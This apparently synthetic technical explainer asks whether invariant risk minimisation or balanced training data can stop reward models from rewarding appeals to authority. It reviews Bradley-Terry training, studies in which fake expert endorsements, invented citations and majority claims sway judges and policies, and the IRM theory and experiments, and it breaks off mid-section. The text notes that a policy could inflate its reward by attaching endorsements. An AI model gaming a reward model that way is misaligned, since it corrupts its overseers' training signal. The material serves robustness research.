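# Can invariant risk minimisation or balanced training data make a reward model ignore appeals to authority?

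## Reward models, authority cues and training environments

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how good people would find the answer. Companies use this number to train language models by reinforcement learning and to pick the best of several candidate answers. Ideally the number would depend only on the quality of the answer, but it may also rise because the text says that a professor, a study or nine people in ten endorse the answer, whether or not the answer is right.

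Invariant risk minimisation and balanced training data are two general remedies that might make a reward model ignore appeals to authority. Invariant risk minimisation keeps only the features whose link with correctness is the same in every source of training data. In balanced data, endorsements are wrong as often as they are right, so there is nothing to learn from them. Whether either remedy suits appeals to authority depends on how reward models learn and on what counts as ignoring an endorsement.

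### Fitting a reward model to preferences

The training data are pairs. An annotator, human or machine, sees a prompt $x$ with two answers and marks the better one. The usual way to turn such marks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out, the probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

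$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the network to maximise the probability of the annotators' choices. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over all pairs.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1.2 and a wrong one 0.2. The gap of 1 means the model predicts a 73% chance that the annotator will prefer the correct answer. If the annotator does, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator prefers the wrong answer, the loss is 1.31 and the correction to the scores is almost three times as strong. The size of the correction is proportional to the predicted probability of the outcome that did not happen, which is 0.73 in the second case and 0.27 in the first.

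*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists four assumptions, one of which is that there are no annotator effects. So if an annotator picks an answer because a professor backs it, the loss treats that choice as evidence of quality like any other, whether or not the deference is a mistake.

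A judge does a similar job to a reward model, but it is a language model instructed to evaluate answers, usually in words. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) distinguishes pairwise judging, where the model states a preference between two answers, from pointwise judging, where it gives each answer a numeric score. A policy is the model that produces the answers, and reinforcement learning makes its well-rewarded answers more likely. The model in *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), for example, is a policy because it answers multiple-choice questions, with prompts that report what most people chose. An improvement in its behaviour is therefore not an improvement in any reward model.

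Much of the evidence on authority cues comes from judges and policies, partly for practical reasons. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran nine kinds of bias test on judges in October 2026. They left out reward models because five of the tests reorder the answers or refer to them by label, which makes no sense for a model that scores each answer alone. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) is an exception, since its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers a reward model as well as judges. Findings about judges may well carry over to reward models, because a reward model is typically a language model that outputs a single score instead of text, but this is an inference, and it is weaker for findings about policies.

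### Authority and consensus cues

An authority cue is text saying that an expert, a study or an institution endorses an answer. It can be vague, such as "studies show" or "experts believe", which *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) includes in its definition of authority bias. It can also be specific. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) attributed one wrong answer to a renowned history expert at Harvard and attached an invented Oxford University Press reference to another.

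A consensus cue is a statement that most people choose a particular answer. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) used the sentence "85% believe that System Star is better" in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. Later studies have mostly kept this form and changed the percentage. Several papers call the effect of such cues bandwagon bias.

Some cues carry more information than a title or a headcount. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) includes prompts that state that a source answers comparable questions correctly 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) treats agreement with a user who claims to be an expert as a different behaviour from deference to an outside source, and only outside sources count as authority cues here.

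For a reward model, it matters a great deal whether an authority cue appears in the prompt or in one of the answers. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that experts have studied the question closely might raise the scores in the pair from 1.2 and 0.2 to 1.7 and 0.7. The gap is still 1 and the probability is still 73%, so the loss does not change. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) state in *Poolwise* that adding any function of the prompt alone to the scores leaves every comparison within that prompt unchanged. Bradley-Terry training therefore neither rewards nor penalises such an offset. The offset does not affect the choice among answers to one prompt, but it can change which answers a developer keeps when filtering a pool drawn from many prompts.

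If an invented citation inside the wrong answer adds 1.5 points to its score, that answer scores 1.7 against the correct answer's 1.2. The citation's effect doesn't cancel because it changes only one of the two scores, so the correct answer's chance of winning falls from 73% to 38%.

A cue in the prompt, which both answers share, can still affect the difference between their scores if the reward model can match the cue to one of them. For example, "a professor says the answer is B" can raise the score of an answer that says B without changing the score of the other. A reward model that scores one unnumbered answer at a time cannot match "90% of people prefer Answer 2" to either answer.

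### How far endorsements move models

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested whether an endorser's rank affects models' answers. They gave 11 open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions from four datasets: algebra problems (AQuA-RAT), law exams (LEXam) and two sets of medical exam questions (MedMCQA and MedQA). Each question appeared in nine versions, one with no endorsement and eight with a single added line saying that a person of a given rank thought a particular answer was correct. Each field had four ranks, and each rank endorsed the right answer once and a wrong answer once. The line gave no reasons, so the wording could not make one endorser more persuasive than another.

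The clearest gradient came from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA. Without any endorsement, the model answered 54.3% of questions correctly. The last column gives the robustness rate, the share of items on which the model's choice stays the same after the cue.

| Endorser | Change in accuracy, right answer endorsed (points) | Change in accuracy, wrong answer endorsed (points) | Robustness rate, wrong answer endorsed |
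|---|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 | 80.0% |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 | 79.7% |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 | 75.8% |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 | 38.6% |

When an endorsement was attributed to a physician, the model's accuracy was about 92% if the endorsement was right and 19% if it was wrong. Wrong endorsements from a physician also made the model more confident. The paper is inconsistent about the first row, the effect of a student's correct endorsement. The text describes the effect as near zero, but the table shows a loss of almost 13 points.

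Results for other models were less even. A physician's endorsement of a wrong answer on MedQA lowered accuracy by 37.9 points for Phi-4-Reasoning and 22.5 for Gemma-2-9B, but only 4.5 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. On the algebra set, Qwen-2.5-14B became 11.4 points *more* accurate when a professor endorsed a wrong answer, which is very unlikely to be deference. Mammen and colleagues read the models' probabilities for the answer letters directly, without letting them write out any reasoning, which probably explains why accuracy on algebra without endorsements was only 18% to 36%. Accuracy that low makes the algebra results hard to interpret, so the medical results deserve more weight.

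The same study found that changing a model's internal activations can reduce the effect. The researchers averaged the activations over answers in an expert's style, subtracted the average for answers in a novice's style, and removed the resulting direction while the model ran. These answers contained no job titles, yet removing the direction moved accuracy on MedMCQA under a physician's wrong endorsements back towards its normal level. Expert titles and expert prose thus seem to share some internal representation, which could make it difficult to remove one and keep the other.

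Not every experiment has found that rank matters. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) discusses one by a different Wang and co-authors, also from 2026, in which stated expertise changed the rate of agreement by no more than 4.4%. It attributes this result to the experiment's design, which described levels of competence instead of naming institutional roles as other experiments do, paired fields of expertise with questions at random, and had users assert their own expertise. This explanation is reasonable, and it suggests that results for "authority" depend heavily on the wording.

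Language-model judges show the same dependence. In 2025 Wang and colleagues found that the full DeepSeek-R1, judging pairs from one preference dataset, fell from 73% accuracy to 37% when a made-up majority backed the wrong answer. By October 2026 the majority cue had lost most of its effect. Lukassen and colleagues found no bandwagon bias in any of five current judges. They counted a judge as biased if it clearly reacted wrongly to at least 5 prompts in 100 beyond chance. Fake citations still changed verdicts, but often against the answer they supported. Among eight models that return a probability for each option without writing text, median accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was attached to the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was attached to the better one. Penalising the citations may have been sensible, since they were invented and some were implausible.

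Access to evidence does not always help a judge resist false authority cues. In a case from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge verified that a database migration had moved all 200 rows but still failed the run after a false "expert" pre-screening note.

### Environments and a running example

An environment is a subset or source of training data with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. For example, it could be one annotation company's output, one website, or one year of user logs. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data from all environments and minimises the average loss. The resulting model may rely on a spurious feature, which predicts the label in training through a link that there is no good reason to expect elsewhere.

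As an example, let $Y$ record whether an answer is correct, which it is half the time. Let $C$ be a content signal that summarises what the question and answer themselves reveal about correctness. It agrees with $Y$ 75% of the time in every environment. Let $A$ be an endorsement stating that the answer is right or wrong. We can set how often $A$ agrees with $Y$ separately for each environment. The errors of $C$ and $A$ are independent given $Y$.

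Suppose there are two training environments of equal size, in which the endorsement agrees with $Y$ 80% and 90% of the time. Pooled, it agrees 85% of the time. Write $c$ and $a$ for the two signals, each $+1$ if it points to "correct" and $-1$ if it points to "wrong". The best score ERM can find is the log-odds that the answer is correct:

$$s = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25}\,c + \ln\frac{0.85}{0.15}\,a \approx 1.10\,c + 1.73\,a$$

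Because 1.73 is larger than 1.10, the sign of $s$ always follows the endorsement. ERM fit the training data correctly, since following the endorsement is right 85% of the time in training and following content is right only 75% of the time. But if the model is deployed where people attach endorsements mainly to bad answers, so that $A$ agrees with $Y$ only 10% of the time, its accuracy drops to 10%.

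The example uses single answers, but it also applies to preference pairs. If every pair contains one correct and one wrong answer, with independent signals, the log-odds that the first is correct equal the difference between the two answers' log-odds scores. The Bradley-Terry loss therefore leads to the same weights within any one environment.

### Three meanings of "ignore"

People who want a reward model to ignore endorsements may want different things. The strictest demand is zero effect on the score: adding, removing or reversing the endorsement leaves the number unchanged. A second is no loss of accuracy when the cue is wrong, compared with having no cue. A third is equal accuracy whichever way the cue points. In the running example, with a positive score read as "correct", the three come apart:

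| Scoring rule | Accuracy, endorsement right | Accuracy, endorsement wrong | Zero effect on score | No loss when wrong | Equal accuracy either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.10c$ | 75% | 75% | yes | yes | yes |
| $1.10c + 0.5a$ | 75% | 75% | no | yes | yes |
| $1.10c + 1.73a$ | 100% | 0% | no | no | no |
| $1.10c - 2a$ | 0% | 100% | no | yes | no |
| Coin toss whenever an endorsement appears | 50% | 50% | no | no | yes |

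The second rule is the main concern in a reward model because it never changes a verdict, so a test that counts changed verdicts would miss it. Yet a policy in training could gain an extra half point on every answer by attaching an endorsement. Lukassen and colleagues observed this kind of shift under several cues, including authority and majority cues. Among models that return probabilities, the median model kept its verdict but shifted its probability by more than 0.10 on roughly a fifth of prompts.

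The fourth rule rejects endorsed answers. It would score very well on a benchmark that attached endorsements only to wrong answers, but it would also reject every correct answer that an expert had endorsed.

Even the first rule satisfies the third demand only because the errors of $C$ and $A$ are independent. Real experts and reward models are presumably both right more often on easy questions. A model whose scores did not depend on endorsements would then still be more accurate where the endorsement was right, so a gap in accuracy would not prove that the model had used the cue.

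## The case for invariant risk minimisation

In the running example, the endorsement is 80% reliable in one environment and 90% reliable in the other, while the content signal is 75% reliable in every environment. Pooling the two environments discards the information that only the endorsement's reliability varies. Invariant risk minimisation uses that information in its training rule.

### The invariance principle

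The idea comes from causal inference. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) considered a target variable $Y$ and its direct causes, which are the inputs to the process that produces $Y$. If someone changes other parts of the system without interfering with $Y$ itself, the distribution of $Y$ given all its direct causes stays the same. The distribution of $Y$ given its effects, or given only some of its causes, may change.

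In the linear case, the assumption is that in every environment $e$

$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant and $X^e$ is the list of measured variables, which may have any distribution. The coefficients $\gamma^*$ are the same in every environment and are nonzero only for a particular set of variables. The noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of those variables and has the same distribution in every environment. Peters and colleagues proved that, in a linear causal model with independent noise, the direct causes of $Y$ form such a set if no intervention acts on $Y$.

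They then used the principle in reverse to find causes. Their procedure tests whether each subset of the variables has the same relation with $Y$ in all environments, and keeps only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. If each test has error rate $\alpha$, the chance that the result contains no false cause is at least $1-\alpha$. With only one environment, the empty set passes and the procedure returns no causes. The inference therefore requires environments that differ, and adding more can only enlarge the set of identifiable causes.

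For a reward model, let $Y$ be whether an answer is correct. Correctness depends on the question and the answer, and endorsements normally come afterwards. If a different website has more careless experts, or more people inventing experts, the relationship between endorsement and correctness changes, but the relationship between content and correctness does not. This is the basic argument for ignoring the endorsement. It assumes that the label records correctness, which would not hold if annotators deferred to experts.

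The principle also restricts how a developer may form environments. Peters and colleagues allow a researcher to split one dataset into environments by a variable that $Y$ does not affect, such as one that precedes $Y$ in time. A developer could therefore split preference data by the site a question came from, but not by whether the endorsement turned out to be right, because that depends on the label.

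### The two-level objective

Testing every subset is hopeless for text. Thirty variables already have more than a billion subsets, and a paragraph does not come with a list of variables in the first place. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, replaced the search over subsets with a learned representation:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that}\quad R^e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \ge\ R^e(w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } w' \text{ and every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}$$

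$\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ is the set of training environments. $\Phi$ turns an input into a representation, and the classifier $w$ turns that representation into a prediction, so $w\circ\Phi$ is the whole model. $R^e$ is the model's average loss in environment $e$, and $w'$ is any other classifier on the same representation.

The outer level is ordinary training, which minimises total loss. The inner level adds the requirement that training $w$ on any single environment alone could not lower its loss there. A representation that keeps a feature whose reliability varies between environments fails this requirement, because each environment would then have a different best classifier.

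With the usual classification loss, the best classifier outputs the probability of $Y$ given the representation, so the constraint requires that probability to be the same in every environment. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, writes this as $Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$, where $E$ is the environment. This means that, given the representation, the environment provides no further information about the label.

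Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, gives the example of a training corpus that repeatedly says Berlin is the capital of France. Ordinary likelihood training makes "Berlin" a probable answer. A reader who saw that the largest source made the claim and every other source denied it would dismiss it. The example supports learning across environments, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to discard consensus cues altogether, because the reader relies on agreement among independent sources.

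A small regression from the 2019 paper shows that ordinary training can give more weight to an effect of the target than to its cause. A variable $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The noise in $X_1$ and $Y$ has variance $\sigma^2$, which differs between environments, and the noise in $X_2$ has variance 1. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in every environment. Regressing on both gives weights of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, so when $\sigma^2$ is 10 the cause gets a weight of 0.09 and the effect gets 0.91. When an expert reads and checks an answer before endorsing it, the endorsement corresponds to $X_2$.

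### The running example by hand

Half of all answers are correct, so the odds start at 1 to 1. A content signal pointing to "correct" multiplies them by $0.75/0.25 = 3$. An endorsement multiplies them by $0.8/0.2 = 4$ in the first environment and by $0.9/0.1 = 9$ in the second. When the two signals conflict, the endorsement's factor divides the odds instead.

| Signals known | Probability correct, 80% environment | Probability correct, 90% environment |
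|---|---|---|
| $C$ points to "correct" | 75% | 75% |
| $A$ points to "correct" | 80% | 90% |
| Both point to "correct" | 92.3% | 96.4% |
| $C$ points to "correct", $A$ to "wrong" | 42.9% | 25.0% |

Only the first row is the same in both columns. Pooling the environments gives the endorsement a factor of $0.85/0.15 \approx 5.7$, so in the last row ERM predicts 34.6%, which is wrong in both environments. This prediction is still the best single one for the mixture, and it agrees with the endorsement.

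There are four possible inputs, one for each combination of $c$ and $a$, and all a representation can do is merge some of them. There are 15 ways to do that. Eleven leave at least one input by itself, and all of these fail, because the probability for any single input changes between environments, as in the last two rows. Four remain:

- Merging by $A$ fails, since 80% is not 90%.
- Merging all the inputs passes, with a probability of 50% in both environments.
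- Merging by whether $C$ and $A$ agree also passes, again with 50% everywhere, because agreement between the signals does not indicate which way they point.
- Merging by $C$ passes, with 75% or 25%.

The constraint thus allows three representations, but only $C$ is useful. The outer level of the objective selects it because $C$ has an average loss of 0.56, lower than the 0.69 of a constant 50% prediction.

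ERM's average training loss is even lower, at 0.35, and its training accuracy is ten points higher. The invariant rule is less accurate in training, but it keeps its accuracy where most endorsements are wrong.

### From the objective to IRMv1

The exact objective is hard to optimise because checking the constraint means solving a separate training problem for every environment each time $\Phi$ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derived a practical version, IRMv1.

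*Invariant Risk Minimization* first replaces the constraint with a penalty that measures how far $w$ is from optimal in each environment. The obvious measure, the squared distance between $w$ and that environment's best classifier, behaves badly. If $\Phi$ shrinks a spurious feature almost to nothing, the best classifier compensates with an enormous coefficient, so the penalty jumps just before the feature disappears. The penalty also approaches zero as $\Phi$ amplifies the spurious feature, even though training needs the penalty to discourage this.

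They therefore measured how far $w$ is from satisfying the equation that defines the optimum. With a least-squares loss and a single output, $w$ is optimal when $\mathbb{E}[\Phi^2]\,w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y] = 0$. The left side is half the derivative of the loss with respect to $w$, and its square changes smoothly with the representation.

A loophole remained. Halving $\Phi$ and doubling $w$ leaves every prediction unchanged but reduces the penalty, so training could escape the penalty by shrinking the representation. Arjovsky and colleagues closed it by fixing $w$ at the number 1. They proved that a single number is enough for linear models: a coefficient vector $v$ is an invariant predictor for some representation exactly when $v^\top\nabla R^e(v) = 0$ in every environment, meaning that a slight stretching or shrinking of $v$ has no first-order effect on the loss. Writing the same derivative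 for a general loss gives IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}}\Big[R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Now $\Phi$ is the whole model and outputs the score directly. $\nabla_{w|w=1.0}$ is the derivative with respect to $w$, taken at $w=1$, where $w$ is an untrained dummy that multiplies every score. $\lambda$ sets the weight of invariance relative to training loss.

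In effect, the penalty tests whether the scores are overconfident or underconfident in each environment. For a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, $w$ would multiply the gap between the two answers' scores. The derivative is positive when smaller gaps would fit the environment better and negative when larger gaps would.

In the running example, with $y=\pm1$ for correct and wrong answers and $s$ for the score, the derivative is $-\mathbb{E}_e[\,y s\,\sigma(-ys)\,]$. For the ERM score $1.10c + 1.73a$, it is $+0.058$ in the 80% environment, where the score gives endorsements too much weight, and $-0.058$ in the 90% environment, where it gives them too little. The two cancel in the pooled data, so ERM leaves the score unchanged. For the content score $1.10c$, the derivative is zero in both environments. Among all scores of the form $uc + va$, only this one and the zero score have no penalty.

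However, the ERM score's penalty is only 0.0067, the sum of the two squared derivatives, while the content score's total loss over the two environments is 0.42 higher than ERM's. The content score therefore has a lower IRMv1 objective than the ERM score only if $\lambda$ is above about 62, and near that value a score with slightly less weight on the endorsement than ERM gives it has a lower objective than either. A developer who adds a mild invariance penalty will get a model that still uses endorsements.

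Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, an image dataset with the same reliabilities as the running example. The model must tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The researchers flipped 25% of the labels, so a digit's shape predicts its label 75% of the time. They then coloured the images so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other and 10% in the test set.

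| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy with colour reversed |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRMv1 recovered most of the performance of a model that could not use colour, even though nobody had specified colour as the feature to ignore. Its scores were not fully invariant, and were least so at the extremes, where there were few examples for estimating the penalty. Extreme scores matter more in a reward model than in a digit classifier, because reinforcement learning and best-of-many selection both favour outputs with the highest scores.

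### The linear guarantee

Two training environments are enough to rule out the endorsement in the running example because the example has only two signals. With hundreds of features, some unreliable combination might look stable in every training environment by chance. The main theorem of the 2019 paper gives conditions under which this cannot happen.

It assumes that $Y^e = Z_1^e\cdot\gamma + \varepsilon^e$, where $Z_1$ contains the stable features, $\gamma$ is the same in every environment, and the noise $\varepsilon^e$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1^e$. A second group of features, $Z_2$, may be related to $Z_1$ and to the noise in any way. The model's input is $X^e = S(Z_1^e, Z_2^e)$, a $d$-dimensional linear mixture of the two groups from which some linear map can recover $Z_1$. The representation $\Phi$ is a $d\times d$ matrix of rank $r$, so it keeps $r$ independent directions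 of the input and discards the rest.

The training environments lie in "linear general position" of degree $r$ if there are more than $d - r + d/r$ of them and if, for every non-zero vector $x$,

$$\dim\operatorname{span}\big\{\mathbb{E}[X^eX^{e\top}]\,x - \mathbb{E}[X^e\varepsilon^e]\big\}_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} > d - r$$

Under these assumptions, $w$ is a least-squares optimum on $\Phi$ in every training environment if and only if $\Phi$ elicits the invariant predictor $\Phi^\top w$ in all environments of this kind, including unsampled ones.

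Suppose, for contradiction, that a predictor passes the test in every training environment but differs from the true stable rule. Its error then gives one vector per environment, of the form inside the braces above, and $\Phi$ maps each of these vectors to zero because the predictor passes the test. But $\Phi$ has rank $r$, so it can map only a $(d-r)$-dimensional space to zero, and by general position the vectors span more than that. No such predictor can therefore exist.

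General position thus requires the environments to differ. Each sufficiently different environment removes a degree of freedom from the set of false solutions, while copies of an existing one remove none. Arjovsky and colleagues also proved that, with enough environments, general position fails only in exceptional cases, just as three random points rarely fall on one line.

The number of environments required depends heavily on how many directions the representation discards. With $d=10$, keeping one direction requires 20 environments and keeping five requires 8. With $d=768$, a common size for a small language model's text representation, keeping one direction requires 1,536 environments, but keeping 767 requires only 3. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

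The guarantee covers extrapolation as well as interpolation. In the regression with $X_1$ and $X_2$, minimising the worst training loss gives a predictor that works for noise levels between the training values, while the invariant predictor works at every level. If the guarantee applied to endorsements, invariant training at reliabilities of 80% and 90% would protect a model when reliability fell to 10%. However, the theorem covers linear regression, and the paper does not prove a counterpart for nonlinear models.

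Later theory has relaxed some of the restrictions. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) gave each environment its own classifier and used the average of these classifiers for all predictions. They adjusted each classifier in turn to reduce the loss in its own environment. At a Nash equilibrium, no classifier can lower its environment's loss by changing alone. They proved that the averages at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors, for any finite number of environments and for many nonlinear classifiers, including a common type of neural network.

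This game has no equilibrium when both signals of the running example are available. One environment's updates keep pushing the average weight on the endorsement towards $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, while the other's keep pushing it towards $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$. The result makes invariance in training easier to find, but extending that invariance to unseen environments still depends on the linear theorem.

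Montagna and Locatello (2026) proved in *Causal learning with the invariance principle* that a base environment and two sufficiently different auxiliary ones are enough to identify the whole causal graph, even when the mechanisms are nonlinear. Their assumptions include invertible mechanisms, no hidden common causes and no selection bias. The theorem applies to measured variables, not to features that a network must extract from text, so it is only an encouraging sign for reward models.

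### Shortcuts in text

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on text in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (November 2026). They compared ERM with IRMv1 on DistilBERT, a small language model with 66 million parameters. They froze the model and trained only a linear layer on its 768-dimensional output, so both methods adjusted the same weights on the same features and differed only in their training objective.

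The experiments created shortcuts, which are spurious features that are easy for a model to use, in three ways. Each has a plausible counterpart among endorsements, although the experiments didn't include any endorsements.

In the first, the label generates the cue. The researchers inserted a neutral word such as "moon" or "sun" before common words like "the" throughout each text, and the inserted word matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. An expert who endorses an answer after checking it creates this kind of link. In the second, a hidden factor influences both the label and the inserted word, just as a writer's care might lead them both to answer correctly and to cite authorities. In the third, the researchers selected texts so that an existing property, such as length or star rating, matched the label in 70% or 90% of cases. A website that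 promotes answers for being either right or well endorsed would also distort the link between correctness and endorsement through selection.

The experiments reversed each cue in the test data and ran all three mechanisms on three tasks: deciding whether a book review is helpful, which of four topics a news article covers, and whether a film plot is a thriller or a romance.

| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews, ERM → IRM | News topics, ERM → IRM | Film genres, ERM → IRM |
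|---|---|---|---|
| Label generates the cue | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM was more accurate in all nine configurations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. When the cue still worked as it had in training, IRM lost 2.2 to 11.7 points. The gain across all configurations is useful for endorsements because a developer rarely knows which mechanism linked them to correct answers.

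The benefit under a hidden common cause, shown in the middle row, seems to depend on details of the set-up. When Grunenwald and colleagues searched for a good value of $\lambda$, they ran the common-cause mechanism on each task at four levels of label noise. In all twelve cases, ERM was more accurate on the shifted test data than IRM with any of the four penalties they tried. They nevertheless write that every version of IRM consistently beat ERM.

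The same search supports IRM more clearly where the label generates the cue. As the share of flipped labels in the book reviews rose from zero to 25%, ERM's accuracy fell from 41.2% to 6.1%, because the noise made content less useful relative to the inserted word. IRM's accuracy with $\lambda=100$ fell only from 67.6% to 67.2%. Reward models learn from noisy human preferences, so they would benefit from this robustness to label noise.

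The researchers also varied the gap in the cue's reliability between the two environments. For two of the mechanisms, they kept the average reliability at 85%, as in the running example, and raised it in one environment by as much as they lowered it in the other. With no gap, IRM has no difference to detect and behaves like ERM. IRM often began to discard the cue when the gap was still small, and its accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened.

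A less artificial test used Bias in Bios, a collection of 397,000 short biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. Each task paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one. Gender matched the stereotype in 99% of biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test set. The researchers also flipped 25% of the training labels, because otherwise a model could have identified the profession from vocabulary without using gender. Average accuracy across ten pairs was 43% with ERM and 79% with IRM, and IRM did better on every pair.

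ERM relied on gender most when the professions were hard to tell apart. It averaged 28% accuracy on the five most similar pairs and 58% on the five least similar. By analogy, a reward model should rely on endorsements most when it cannot assess the answer's quality, which is also when a false endorsement is hardest to catch. IRM did not always solve the problem. On attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, it raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

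### A cue that already has a meaning

Words like "moon" have no bearing on whether a book review is helpful. But "Harvard professor" has associations before reward training starts, and in the experiments by Mammen and colleagues, expert titles seemed to share an internal representation with expert prose. The closest test of a cue with prior associations also comes from Grunenwald and colleagues, who used the names of two actors.

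They trained models to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In 5% of the training reviews, they replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman's or Adam Sandler's. In one training environment, Freeman's name always went with positive reviews and Sandler's with negative ones. In the other, this pattern held 85% of the time. They tested the models on each review in its original form, with the name that matched its sentiment, and with the name that contradicted it.

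ERM's accuracy was 75.9% on the original reviews, 87.0% with the matching name and 57.4% with the contradicting one. IRM with $\lambda=100$ scored 71.6%, 72.6% and 67.1%. IRM therefore narrowed the gap between the best and worst conditions from almost 30 points to 5.5, but its accuracy was more than four points lower on the original reviews, which contained no inserted name. The penalty evidently suppressed some of the model's ability to classify sentiment along with its reliance on the names.

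The table covers the full range of penalties. The third and fourth columns give the loss of accuracy when the contradicting name appears, so a negative number means the name improved accuracy. The last column averages the absolute values of these two losses.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Accuracy over all conditions | Loss on negative reviews naming Freeman (points) | Loss on positive reviews naming Sandler (points) | Average size of effect (points) |
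|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 | 18.6 |
| 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 | 14.7 |
| 25 | 74.0% | 16.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 | 8.3 |
| 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 | 10.0 |

A mild penalty reduced reliance on the names without lowering overall accuracy. Stronger penalties reduced it further, but accuracy began to fall. Grunenwald and colleagues summarise reliance by averaging the two losses with their signs, and this average improves up to $\lambda=100$, where it reaches 4.9 points. Part of that improvement comes from opposite effects cancelling out. Between 75 and 100, Freeman's name began to matter more again, while Sandler's name started to make the model more likely to call a positive review positive. Judged by the size of the effects regardless of sign, $\lambda=100$ was worse than $\lambda=50$.

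The researchers suggest that one penalty weakened the influence of the two names at different rates because the frozen model associated them with sentiment to different degrees. If so, endorsements would be even harder to neutralise, because a reward model's inputs cite thousands of experts, journals and institutions with different reputations. A value of $\lambda$ that neutralises "a doctor" might leave "the World Health Organization" influential and cause an endorsement from "a blogger" to raise the score.

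The best penalty also changed with how common the names were. When 10% of training reviews contained a name, $\lambda=10$ gave the highest overall accuracy. At 25%, accuracy was highest at $\lambda=25$ and $\lambda=50$, and $\lambda=50$ cut the signed average from 29.1 points to 11.5. A developer can't find the right value from the training loss. For their main experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues chose $\lambda=100$ by comparing accuracy on shifted test data. Doing the same for endorsements would require examples in which the experts are wrong.

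## What the guarantee requires and where it fails

Invariant risk minimisation succeeds in the running example partly because the example has four properties that help it. The endorsement is more reliable in one environment than in the other, there is only one kind of endorsement, the content signal is wrong a quarter of the time, and nothing in an answer reveals which environment it came from. Real preference data may lack any of these properties, and theorems and counterexamples from 2020 onwards show how the method fails without them.

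### The cue's reliability must vary

If the endorsement were 85% reliable in both environments, an endorsed answer would have the same chance of being correct in each, so the constraint would allow the reward model to rely on the endorsement just as it allows it to rely on content.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, proved that extra data cannot repair this. In their model, the label $Y$ is a linear function of the invariant features plus noise, and environment $e$ generates the spurious features from the label:

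$$X_{\mathrm{sp}}^{(e)} = \mu^{(e)}\,Y + \eta^{(e)}$$

Here $\eta^{(e)}$ is noise and $\mu^{(e)}$ is the strength of the link. If $\mu^{(e)}$ is the same in all environments, the spurious features also have a fixed relation to the label, so no amount of data is enough to identify the invariant part.

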